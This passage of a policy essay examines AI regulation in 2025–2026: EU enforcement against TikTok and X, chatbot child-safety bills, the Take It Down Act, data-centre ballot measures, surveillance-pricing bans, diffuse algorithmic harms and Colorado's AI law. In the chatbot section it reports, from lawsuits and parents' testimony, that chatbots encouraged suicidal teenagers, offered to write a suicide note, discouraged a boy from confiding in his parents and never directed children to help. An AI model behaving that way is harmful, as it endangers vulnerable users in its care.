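The cases against TikTok come closer to addressing amplification. In February 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that infinite scroll and similar features could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In November the Commission turned to the recommendation algorithm. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports its preliminary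 view that the feed risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok rejected that too. Preliminary findings carry no fine, and the company can reply to them.

Children's safety and addictive design were recurring themes in the Commission's work in the first half of 2026, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an analysis published by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. This focus makes political sense because a child who can't stop scrolling is a sympathetic victim, and protecting her doesn't require officials to judge anyone's politics. The Commission also opened a case in December 2024 on how TikTok handled election risks, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote over alleged online manipulation. In that case, the regulator has to decide how much visibility a candidate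 should have had, which makes accusations of censorship much harder to answer.

### The dispute between Washington and Brussels

The Trump administration makes that accusation against the whole system. Just before Christmas 2025, the State Department imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had promoted the DSA, and on several people who campaign against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex". Kaye, who had criticised the NetzDG in 2017, defends Europe in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* (2026), arguing that European regulators neither censor nor discriminate between viewpoints.

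The fines so far mostly support Kaye, since they were for fake verification, missing data and unsafe goods, not opinions. The critics' best evidence is a letter Breton sent to Elon Musk, the owner of X, in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Trump live on the platform. Breton reminded him of the DSA and warned about the amplification of harmful content. The Commission said it hadn't approved the letter's timing or wording, but the episode showed how a candidate about to speak might view a duty to reduce "systemic risk".

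The United States has since joined Musk's attempt to overturn the €120 million fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In July 2026, members of Congress asked Trump to investigate the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, a separate competition law, under American trade law (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Three days later he threatened new tariffs. Campbell (2026), in *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*, attributes the threat to a penalty under the Digital Markets Act for how Google ranked search results and restricted app developers. The speech dispute and the trade dispute now reinforce each other, although they involve different laws.

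In Gorwa's model, a foreign government can reduce both the will to regulate and the power to do it. He found no sign that Washington had pressed Germany to drop the NetzDG in 2017, and the absence of such pressure may have helped the law pass. The EU has more power to resist than Germany because its market is much larger, and it issued its November finding against TikTok after the tariff threat. But TikTok's parent company is Chinese, so the finding is a weak test of whether the EU will be as firm with American platforms.

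## Organised complaint: chatbots, deepfakes, pricing and data centres

In the fights over content moderation, both sides had organised groups, and each could block the other. Most people with a grievance never organise. A well-known social science theory tries to explain who does, and four AI issues that moved quickly through American politics in 2025 and 2026 test it: children's use of chatbots, sexual deepfakes, data centres, and prices that companies set from a shopper's personal data. The theory predicts that very little should have happened on pricing.

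### Who organises, and why

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. A law that helps a group helps all its members, including those who did nothing to get it passed, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. In Olson's model, a member who would receive a fraction F of the group's total gain V will pay for a campaign costing C only if F × V is greater than C.

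Suppose a pricing trick costs each of eight million New Yorkers $50 a year, a total of $400 million. A $1 million campaign to ban it would save the city's shoppers 400 times its cost in the first year, but a shopper who funded the campaign alone would save only $50. A company that makes $20 million a year from the trick would have good reason to spend $1 million defending it. Olson concluded that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Large groups organise mainly when they can make people join or offer members something outsiders don't get, such as the legal help a trade union provides.

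Olson's theory works best for groups with a financial stake. He thought it less useful for charities and other groups that people join out of conviction. Parents who campaign after a child's death are a clear example. Some of them work for years to pass a law that can't make up for their loss.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended the idea from groups to policies in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He asked whether people expect a policy's benefits to go to a few or to many, and its costs to fall on a few or on many. These are the costs of the policy, not of the harm it addresses.

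| Wilson's term | Who gains | Who pays | An AI example | What Wilson expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client politics | A few | Many | State tax breaks for data centres | It passes quietly, because the people who pay hardly notice. |
| Entrepreneurial politics | Many | A few | A ban on setting prices from shoppers' personal data | It fails unless somebody takes up the cause and rouses the public. |
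| Interest-group politics | A few | A few | Rezoning a field beside a neighbourhood for one data centre | Two organised sides fight it out, and most other people ignore them. |
| Majoritarian politics | Many | Many | Lessons about AI in public schools, paid for from general taxes | Few groups lobby, and it passes if enough people think it worthwhile. |

Wilson's standard example of an entrepreneur was Ralph Nader, whose attacks on American carmakers in the 1960s led to federal safety rules. Wilson classified policies by how people perceive them, so a news story can move a policy from one row to another. An amendment can too, as the chatbot bills show.

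### Parents and chatbot companies

Rules to protect children from chatbots start in the entrepreneurial row, because any family might benefit and a handful of companies would bear the costs. Parents took up the cause.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of confiding in a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. The ABA Journal reports from court documents that he discussed his suicidal thoughts with the chatbot and that it encouraged him. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that year, and the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers tackle potential dangers of AI chatbots* (2025) describes how she then began campaigning.

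A California couple say that ChatGPT discouraged their 16-year-old son from telling them about his distress and offered to write him a suicide note, according to the magazine Governing. In Colorado, 13-year-old Juliana Peralta died in November 2023, less than three months after she opened a Character.AI account. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, says Juliana told a chatbot more than 50 times that she wanted to take her own life, but it never offered help or alerted anyone (Kiowa County Press' *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids*). Weeks after Juliana's parents sued, Character.AI said it would bar users under 18.

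These cases have nearly every feature of a politically legible harm. The families also have evidence that other grieving families seldom have, because the chatbot's messages are in writing and a parent can read them aloud to a committee.

Garcia did much the same in Sacramento. In *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243*, she says that the chatbot never referred Sewell to a crisis line or told him that it was an AI. She argues that this happened because companies design chatbots to win people's trust and keep them talking. In Deborah Stone's terms, Garcia traced a mechanical cause back to the people who had designed the machine. She adds that the Google and Apple app stores had both listed the app as safe for children 12 and over.

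In October 2025 California became the first state to regulate companion chatbots, with Senate Bill 243, according to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the bill's definition of a companion chatbot as an AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with some exemptions. Operators must tell users they are talking to software and must have a procedure for responding when someone mentions suicide. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot producing sexual images or urging sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue.

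Other states followed quickly. A 2026 New York law limits the chatbot features that companies may offer to children (Lewis 2026, *Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*). Kentucky was the first state to sue Character.AI, and Florida the first to sue OpenAI. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle Garcia's case on undisclosed terms. By August the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, had counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* said youth protection was "resonating most with people".

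Congress has moved more slowly. Before a committee vote in April 2026, parents wrote to the leaders of two Senate committees supporting strict safeguards (Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026)). The committee was considering the GUARD Act, led by the Republican Josh Hawley, which would bar minors from using AI companions. A rival bill from the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz, the CHATBOT Act, would instead require companies to offer family accounts that parents control. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) calls it an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive a free-speech challenge, since courts have struck down many state laws on children's online safety. In July, Constantin's *Congress's AI bill pile-up* (2026) surveyed more AI bills, including chatbot safeguards for minors, and predicted that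 almost none would pass.

### How the companies changed the bills

Companies facing a popular bill can oppose it or try to rewrite it. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* (March 2026) compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law Oregon had just passed. All six closely followed the Oregon text, but with changes that favoured the industry.

Five of the six bills exempted chatbots that are part of another service, which could release Google and Meta from the rules while a company that offers only a chatbot would have to comply. The bills also restricted who could sue, and the strictest let only the state attorney general enforce the rules. Supporters of that restriction say private lawsuits encourage frivolous claims. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that attorneys general often lack the staff and money to enforce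 such laws. The bills also narrowed when a company must treat a user as a child. In Arizona the rules would cover only account holders, so they would not protect a child who used a free chatbot without an account.

Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. The company didn't answer Transformer's questions about who had written the exemptions. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said it had seen no model bill. It also argued, reasonably, that a company can't be sure a user is a minor without collecting more personal data from everyone. In September 2026 NPR reported that Google had helped write such bills while seeking exemptions from them.

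Colorado's chatbot bill came closest to splitting the campaign, and Montoya testified against it. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* calls it a bill "written by Google lobbyists", a campaign group's accusation that goes beyond what Transformer could establish. The bill passed its last vote by 24 to 11 and went to the governor. A campaigner who testified beside Montoya argues in Slow Tech Revolution's *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead* that it was worse than doing nothing. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance explained the reasoning to Transformer, saying that legislators would feel they had fixed the problem and would not come back to it.

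Wilson's table explains what happened better than either side's account of motives. A rule that binds every chatbot company is entrepreneurial politics. An amendment exempting the largest companies benefits two or three firms and spreads the burden over families who will never read the definitions, so it is client politics, even though the bill itself is popular. Pepper Culpepper's idea of quiet politics also applies, because the parents drew public attention to the subject but not to the definitions and enforcement clauses, which the companies had lawyers working on full time.

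### Sexual deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

Congress passed one law on AI harms with almost no opposition, the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Platforms that host users' posts must remove such an image, and try to remove identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal requirement.

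The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote in February 2025, the House passed it by 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it in May. Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored it in the Senate, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. The best-known claimant was Elliston Berry, a Texas girl who was 14 when a classmate used software to turn an ordinary photograph of her into a fake nude. The picture stayed on Snapchat for months, until Cruz's office contacted the company.

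Sympathetic victims don't fully explain that vote, since the parents campaigning over chatbots have them too. It mattered more that nobody with lobbyists stood to lose much. Most of the burden falls on the people who make and post the images, and they have no organised lobby. Large platforms already prohibited such pictures, so the law required them to do faster what they said they already did, and Meta, Google and Snap endorsed it. Almost every state also had a law against sharing real intimate images without consent, and including artificial ones was a small step. Wilson's scheme has no good category for a policy that burdens people too ashamed or too frightened of prosecution to defend themselves.

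The Act also avoided the dispute that stalls most rules on content moderation, because Republicans and Democrats agree that these images should come down. Civil-liberties groups objected to the method because they expected platforms to delete lawful posts to be safe, a concern France's Constitutional Council shared when it struck down the 24-hour rule. They also warned that people could use false complaints to remove lawful pictures or embarrassing news photographs. Trump told Congress that he planned to use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

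That objection is serious, because a moderator usually can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. It had little effect because it concerned people who might later lose a lawful post, and they had no well-known victim like Elliston Berry to represent them. Many of the critics also supported the criminal part of the law, so they were arguing about the details of a bill whose purpose they shared.

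### Data centres on the ballot

A data centre is a building full of computers that store and process data for other people, and the largest new ones train and run AI. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). CNBC described the measures as restrictions, but a yes vote on 13 of them would have allowed or supported data centres, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tally. Voters mostly approved the restrictions and rejected the other measures, so 40 of the 41 results went against data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks down the results.

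| What voters decided | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned data centres completely | 5 |
| Banned most data centres, or only large ones | 12 |
| Paused development for six months | 3 |
| Required zoning, a public vote or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Refused a rezoning or an agreement that would have helped a project | 6 |
| Voted against data centres in an advisory question | 9 |
| Rejected an extra review of developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

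Harwood was the industry's only win. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77 percent of voters in these contests opposed development. But Mahoney overstates the results by writing that voters elsewhere had banned construction or halted all planned facilities, because nine of the votes were only advisory.

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worried about the centres' demand for water, electricity and land, and about noise from cooling systems and generators. Supporters pointed to jobs, investment and property taxes. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time. He also called the choice of sites an environmental justice issue, because companies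 were picking marginalised and mostly Black communities. Mahoney traces the movement largely to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's xAI.

Almost none of the opposition to data centres is about what AI does. A resident could make the same complaint about generator noise if the computers only streamed films. But the complaint reached officials through zoning law and the local ballot, which are much older than AI, and it was about a place that neighbours could point to. Gearino (2026), in *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election*, shows Alicia Doty on her land in Sunbury, Ohio, near a farm field where a developer has proposed a data centre. Sunbury voted to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.

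The votes support Olson fairly well. Residents near a site are a small group with a lot to lose, and a petition in a small town needs few signatures. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found in September that citizens' petitions had put 31 of the 38 measures then scheduled for the year on the ballot, and local governments had referred the other seven. Ohio also had a proposed statewide amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. Its backers needed 413,487 signatures by 1 July and didn't get them, although 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban in a Bowling Green State University poll in October. The comparison isn't exact, because a permanent constitutional ban goes further than a temporary one, but the statewide campaign had a harder task than the local ones, even with a larger public to draw on.

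The same process makes the 40-to-1 score a poor guide to national opinion. Towns voted mainly because opponents had already organised, and towns that were content with their data centre had no reason to hold a vote. The results still mattered to politicians beyond those towns. Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his winning Senate campaign in Ohio, calling his opponent Jon Husted "the face of data centers".

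### Why surveillance pricing became legible

Surveillance pricing means using a shopper's personal data, such as location, browsing history or past purchases, to set the price that shopper sees. It looks like a harm that Olson's theory predicts people will put up with, because the cost is spread over all shoppers, each overcharge is small, and victims see only their own price, with no sign that someone else got a better one.

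New York City's council nevertheless voted 44 to 5 on 12 November 2026 to prohibit surveillance pricing, online and in shops, with fines of up to $1,000 for each violation. *NYC Council Introduction 891* (intro.nyc, 2026) still listed the bill on 4 December as awaiting the signature of Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who supports it. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that New York would be the second city with a ban, after Seattle, and that New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already have similar laws.

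Part of the explanation is that shoppers can uncover the harm by comparing phones. The council cited an investigation in which Target's app offered the same 55-inch television for $499 or $599, depending on whether the shopper was in the store or in its car park. Accounts differ on where the price was lower. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, puts the lower price inside the store, whereas Smalley describes a $5 million settlement in 2022 over lower prices outside it. Either way, two prices for the same television are easy to understand. A job applicant whom screening software keeps ranking last can't uncover the harm this way, because she can't compare her ranking with another applicant's.

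NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing* cites a study in which some users of the grocery service Instacart paid up to 23 percent more than others for the same item in the same shop at the same time. That could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, a figure that is easier for a politician to use in a speech than a few cents on a jar of peanut butter. Different prices don't prove that a company used personal data to set them, however, because it can also vary prices at random to see what people will accept.

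Politicians tied surveillance pricing to affordability, which voters already cared about. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, who sponsored the bill, said the practice "worsens the affordability crisis". ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) reports that the state's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed its ban in July as a way to make groceries cheaper. The protests over George Floyd's murder similarly drew political attention to face recognition. Menin is close to Wilson's idea of an entrepreneur, and she had a consumer-protection department ready to enforce the law.

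The moral argument was strongest when it concerned customers in need. The council cited a whistleblower at a large ride-hailing company who said its app charged people more when their phone battery was low, because they might have no other way home. People are offended at being charged extra for being desperate, whatever the sum. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Smalley that consumers find it "viscerally offensive" to be sized up for what they would pay. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, similarly testified that using New Yorkers' personal information to set prices is unfair and should be banned (EPIC, 2026).

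Business did organise against the bill, as Olson would expect. *Julie Menin's surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026) reports that Menin answered arguments from opponents including Uber. The Partnership for New York City, an employers' group, objected in *Partnership Testimony on Int. 891* (2026) that the bill covered any price based "in whole or in part" on personal data. It argued that this would include a birthday discount or a cheaper rate for a customer about to cancel, and that fines could become enormous across millions of individual prices. The technology trade group NetChoice (2026) told the council that the ban would threaten discounts New Yorkers rely on. The bill permits genuine discounts, including loyalty schemes and reductions for students and veterans. A court may have to decide whether a "we miss you" offer to one lapsed customer counts as genuine.

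The Partnership also called the city's bill unnecessary because the state legislature had passed its own in June. Governor Kathy Hochul had still not signed the state bill by mid-November.

The opponents had a weak position because most companies suspected of surveillance pricing deny using it, and a company that denies a practice can't easily argue that banning it would be ruinous. That left the opponents defending discounts, which the council could exempt.

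Success on pricing hasn't extended to other uses of shoppers' data. In its statement welcoming the vote, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York civil-rights group, again asked the council to ban face recognition in shops and other places open to the public.

### The charge of moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how newspapers, police and magistrates reacted to fights between youth gangs at English seaside towns. The fights were real, but in Cohen's view the reaction was out of all proportion to them. Calling a reaction a moral panic therefore means calling it disproportionate, which can be true even when the harm is real.

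ITIF's Ambrose (2026) criticises the chatbot bills in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. She writes that lawmakers reflexively try to protect children from every new technology, and that they are now copying rules from social media, such as age checks and bans, that didn't work there. ITIF takes money from technology companies, and it also criticised San Francisco's face recognition ban. History still gives her argument some support, since earlier generations worried in similar terms about comic books and video games.

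Bereaved parents can reply that the deaths happened and that the conversations are on record. Ambrose agrees that the harm is real, and writes that child suicides and other recent events "establish a clear need for effective chatbot regulations".

It is harder to establish how large the harm is and how much of it chatbots cause. The transcripts show what a chatbot wrote to a child in distress, but not what the child would have done without it, and suicide usually has several causes. Expert witnesses in the lawsuits might have tested this, but Garcia's case ended in a settlement in January 2026, without a verdict. A few well-documented deaths also don't reveal how many children chatbots have harmed, or how many they have helped by persuading them to talk to someone. These gaps justify the further research Ambrose asks for, but they are a weak reason to delay a rule that chatbots must respond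 properly when a child mentions suicide, because such a rule has little downside even if the cases are rare.

Most of the disagreement is about remedies. Ambrose supports rules on conversations about suicide and on the misuse of fictional characters that children like, both of which address what happened in Sewell's case. She also wants parents to be able to mark a phone or computer as a child's, and apps to be required to check for the mark. She opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors and legal limits on time. Her objection to age checks has some force because of the privacy concern that Chamber of Progress raised.

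Some remedies fit the documented cases badly. California requires chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't human, and many other bills have similar rules. But the *New York Times* reported in 2024 that Sewell knew he was talking to a machine. The rule on suicidal conversations is closer to Garcia's complaint, which was that the chatbot stayed in character when he needed help. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots unless the company could show they were safe. He said the stricter bill might in effect ban children from using such tools. Weiner (2026), in *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, thinks comprehensive privacy law and large penalties for injuring children would do more, because they would change how the companies make money.

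The charge of panic applies more naturally to surveillance pricing. Smalley notes that lawmakers are acting despite limited public evidence of the practice. The FTC did not order companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay until October 2026, when it sent orders to nine, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target. But New York's ban will have little effect on a company that doesn't use surveillance pricing and can keep its ordinary discounts, so acting before the evidence is in may be a reasonable risk. Banning chatbots for everyone under 18 would be a much worse mistake if chatbots turned out to help more children than they hurt.

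Data on chatbots should improve from July 2027, when SB 243 starts requiring operators to report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they have referred users to a crisis service.

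## Diffuse harm: AI harms without a clear victim or culprit

A diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people, so few of them notice it or can prove it. Each person's share is small, but the total may be trivial or enormous, and often nobody knows which. Shoppers can catch surveillance pricing by comparing prices on two phones, and in New York the council's speaker took up the issue. Most diffuse harms have neither an easy test nor a political champion.

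### Three points off every application

Suppose the ranking software only lowers the chance that the applicant with a two-year gap in her work history gets an interview, from 10 percent to 7 percent for each job. Over forty applications, she should expect about three interviews instead of four. If she gets two, she can't conclude much, because a fairly treated applicant would get two or fewer by chance about 22 percent of the time.

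Suppose 5,000 employers use the software and together receive a million applications a year from people with similar gaps. Because of the software, those people lose 30,000 interviews and, if one interview in ten leads to a job, 3,000 jobs. Other applicants get the jobs, so the economy may lose nothing, but the same people are at a disadvantage with all 5,000 employers. When each employer sorts its own applications, a recruiter who dislikes gaps affects only that employer's applicants. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary rule becomes a serious moral problem when so many institutions use it that it shuts the same people out of a whole area of life.

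A vendor with records on 3,000 applicants with gaps and 3,000 without could detect a three-point difference in an afternoon, but no applicant could establish it alone.

### Why individual complaints miss it

To explain why law handles diffuse harm badly, *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) separates individual, collective and societal harm. Individual harm affects one identifiable person, such as a man who suffers discrimination because face recognition is biased. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group. Societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares, such as living in a country that treats its citizens equally, so it also affects people the system was never used on. In these terms, a diffuse harm is usually a collective harm made up of very small individual ones, and it may be a societal harm as well.

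European law relies mostly on injured individuals to complain. Smuha gives several reasons why they may never do so. Many people don't know that a system has harmed them, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. Others know, but their loss is too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit (the threshold problem). Still others agreed to the practice in return for something they wanted, such as a free service, and their consent also weakens objections made on their behalf. An outsider willing to sue for everyone often can't, because courts usually require a claimant whose own right is at stake.

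The culprit can be as hard to identify as the victim. Several suppliers may have built parts of the system, several people in an organisation may have shaped how it is used, and many organisations may use it at once. In the hiring example, each of the 5,000 employers can truthfully say that its own decisions did almost no harm to any one applicant.

Smuha looks to environmental law for remedies, because pollution also builds up from many small acts and shows its effects late. EU law requires an impact assessment, open to public comment, before a project that may significantly damage the environment. A public agency publishes data on the state of the environment. People can demand information and challenge some official decisions without proving personal harm.

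Smuha credited the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act with moving enforcement from individuals to public authorities, but noted that it gave citizens no right to complain to those authorities. The final Act, passed in 2024, lets anyone submit a complaint if they have reason to think a company has broken it. Smuha acknowledges that the environmental comparison is limited, because officials can measure an oil spill more easily than damage to the rule of law. A gap in interview rates is also easier to measure than damage to the rule of law, provided that somebody can get the records.

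Small harms can also pile up within one person's life. Lu (2024), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, describes algorithmic harms as ubiquitous, intangible and cumulative. One app's record of a user's location reveals little, but a data broker that combines a hundred such records can work out where she sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. Lu argues that these harms grow because secrecy about how the systems work stops people detecting them and weak accountability stops anyone correcting them. American courts add to the problem by often refusing to recognise intangible privacy harms, a point Lu takes from Citron and Solove (2022).

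Her remedies include impact assessments that count cumulative harm instead of judging each use in isolation. Some of her causal claims go further than the evidence. She writes that algorithmic harms have contributed to widespread mental health problems in teenagers and to the attack on the US Capitol, but the best experiments on social media feeds have found small effects on political attitudes or none. The fact that harms accumulate is a reason to look for a large total, but it doesn't show that the total is large.

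### Unseen, unclaimed or kept off the agenda

A diffuse harm can go unaddressed because nobody sees it, because nobody with influence takes it up, or because people with power keep it off the political agenda. More than one of these causes may apply to the same harm, and each needs a different remedy.

In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon defined slow violence as "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight". His examples include toxic waste, deforestation and the poisons that wars leave in the soil. Such damage lacks the dramatic moment that news coverage favours, and by the time people fall ill, the company may have left and officials may have changed jobs. Nixon thought writers and activists could tell the story of this damage. Some AI researchers fear that humans will gradually lose influence over important decisions, which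 would be just as hard to picture.

Researchers and reporters have documented other harms well, but no organisation keeps pressing the lawmakers who could act on them. James Q. Wilson expected that a rule benefiting many people and burdening a few would fail unless somebody took up the cause.

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that powerful people can keep an issue from coming up by confining politics to questions that don't threaten them. Earlier researchers had measured power by watching who won open disputes. But a professor with a grievance, for example, may say nothing at a faculty meeting because he expects his colleagues to think him disloyal, and the minutes will record no disagreement. Bachrach and Baratz called such an outcome a nondecision.

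Nondecisions are difficult to study because they leave so little evidence. Matthew Crenson addressed this problem in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing places with similar problems. The neighbouring steel towns of Gary and East Chicago, Indiana, both had filthy air. East Chicago passed an air pollution law in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. U.S. Steel dominated Gary, while East Chicago had several large employers. Crenson found that U.S. Steel had hardly needed to lobby, since local leaders guessed what it would dislike. In his wider comparison of 51 cities, air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

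Critics such as Nelson Polsby replied that the people of Gary may have cared more about jobs than clean air. People can stay silent out of fear, ignorance or contentment, and comparing cities can't fully separate these causes.

| What stops the harm | A sign of it | What can restart it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees it | Victims blame bad luck or themselves | Someone with a duty to examine the records |
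| Nobody with influence claims it | Good reporting leads to no bill | An organisation that can sue, bargain or deliver votes |
| Powerful people keep it off the agenda | Similar places act and this one never debates it | A court, a higher level of government or a public leak |

### Hiring and lending

Good records let researchers detect small price gaps in mortgage lending. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett et al., 2022) compared Black and Latino borrowers in the United States with other borrowers whose loans carried the same risk to the lender, and found that the minority borrowers paid over $450 million more a year in total. The gaps at online lenders, which rely on algorithms, were about as large as those at traditional lenders on some types of loan and smaller on others. An early version of the study put the difference on home-purchase loans at about 0.08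 of a percentage point, or roughly $200 a year on a $250,000 mortgage. A borrower can't see the rate that an equally risky white borrower got, and few would sue over $200.

Job applicants have less evidence to work with. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday after more than a hundred employers that used its products turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested to him that no person had read his application. In May 2025 a federal judge let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday denies that its software discriminates. Mobley had an unusually long run of rejections and an existing law to use, but the court still had to decide whether a software vendor could be liable for its customers' hiring.

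New York City has required employers since July 2023 to publish yearly bias audits of some automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. They note that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so a missing audit may be legal. The city relied heavily on complaints to enforce the law, but the state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received two in two years. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

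### Colorado's AI law

In 2024 Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive AI law, which tried to make companies look for the harm themselves. It covered decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), it required companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments and report to the attorney general.

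Those duties never took effect. Almost as soon as Governor Jared Polis signed the law, he, the attorney general and the law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it, citing the industry's concerns (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Talks failed in the spring of 2025. Polis called a special session that August, and Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* counted four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists. Rodriguez said the technology industry abandoned a compromise overnight, after consumer groups, educators, labour and business had accepted it (Alamosa Citizen). The legislature moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026.

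Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, claiming that Colorado's AI law violated free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to intervene. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Four days later legislators introduced a replacement. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

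Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the main duties of the new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the software's role in plain language within 30 days. They can correct factual errors in their data and ask a person to reconsider. EPIC notes that the rewrite dropped the earlier law's duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments and reports.

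The applicant with the gap in her work history would benefit from this, because she would learn that software had ranked her. Correcting her data wouldn't help, since the gap is accurate, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that people can't demand corrections to scores or predictions. A human reviewer might give her a fairer reading. Colorado kept the parts of the law that help an individual with a complaint, but it no longer requires anyone to measure the diffuse harm by comparing applicants with gaps to applicants without them, which is the only way to find the missing three points.

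California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They give people more information, and often a way to opt out or appeal, but they apply only where software substantially replaces human judgment. A hiring system can fall outside the rules if a recruiter knows how to interpret its ranking, considers the rest of the application and has the authority to overrule it. Colorado's law also covers software that merely guides or assists a decision.

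Enforcement will focus on flagrant cases. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. Applicants get no new right to sue. In the cover letter to its draft rules of October 2026, the attorney general's department said it would concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", a description that does not fit a small, unintended drop in some applicants' chances. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that such a promise is not binding and asked for a further twelve months before companies must comply.

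The harm in Colorado did have claimants. Consumer groups, civil-liberties organisations and trade unions defended the 2024 law, and EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules in October. The dispute was also not a nondecision in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, because legislators fought over the law in public for two years. A proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Polis supported and the US Senate voted down in 2025, would have come closer to one by taking the issue off the agenda in every state at once.

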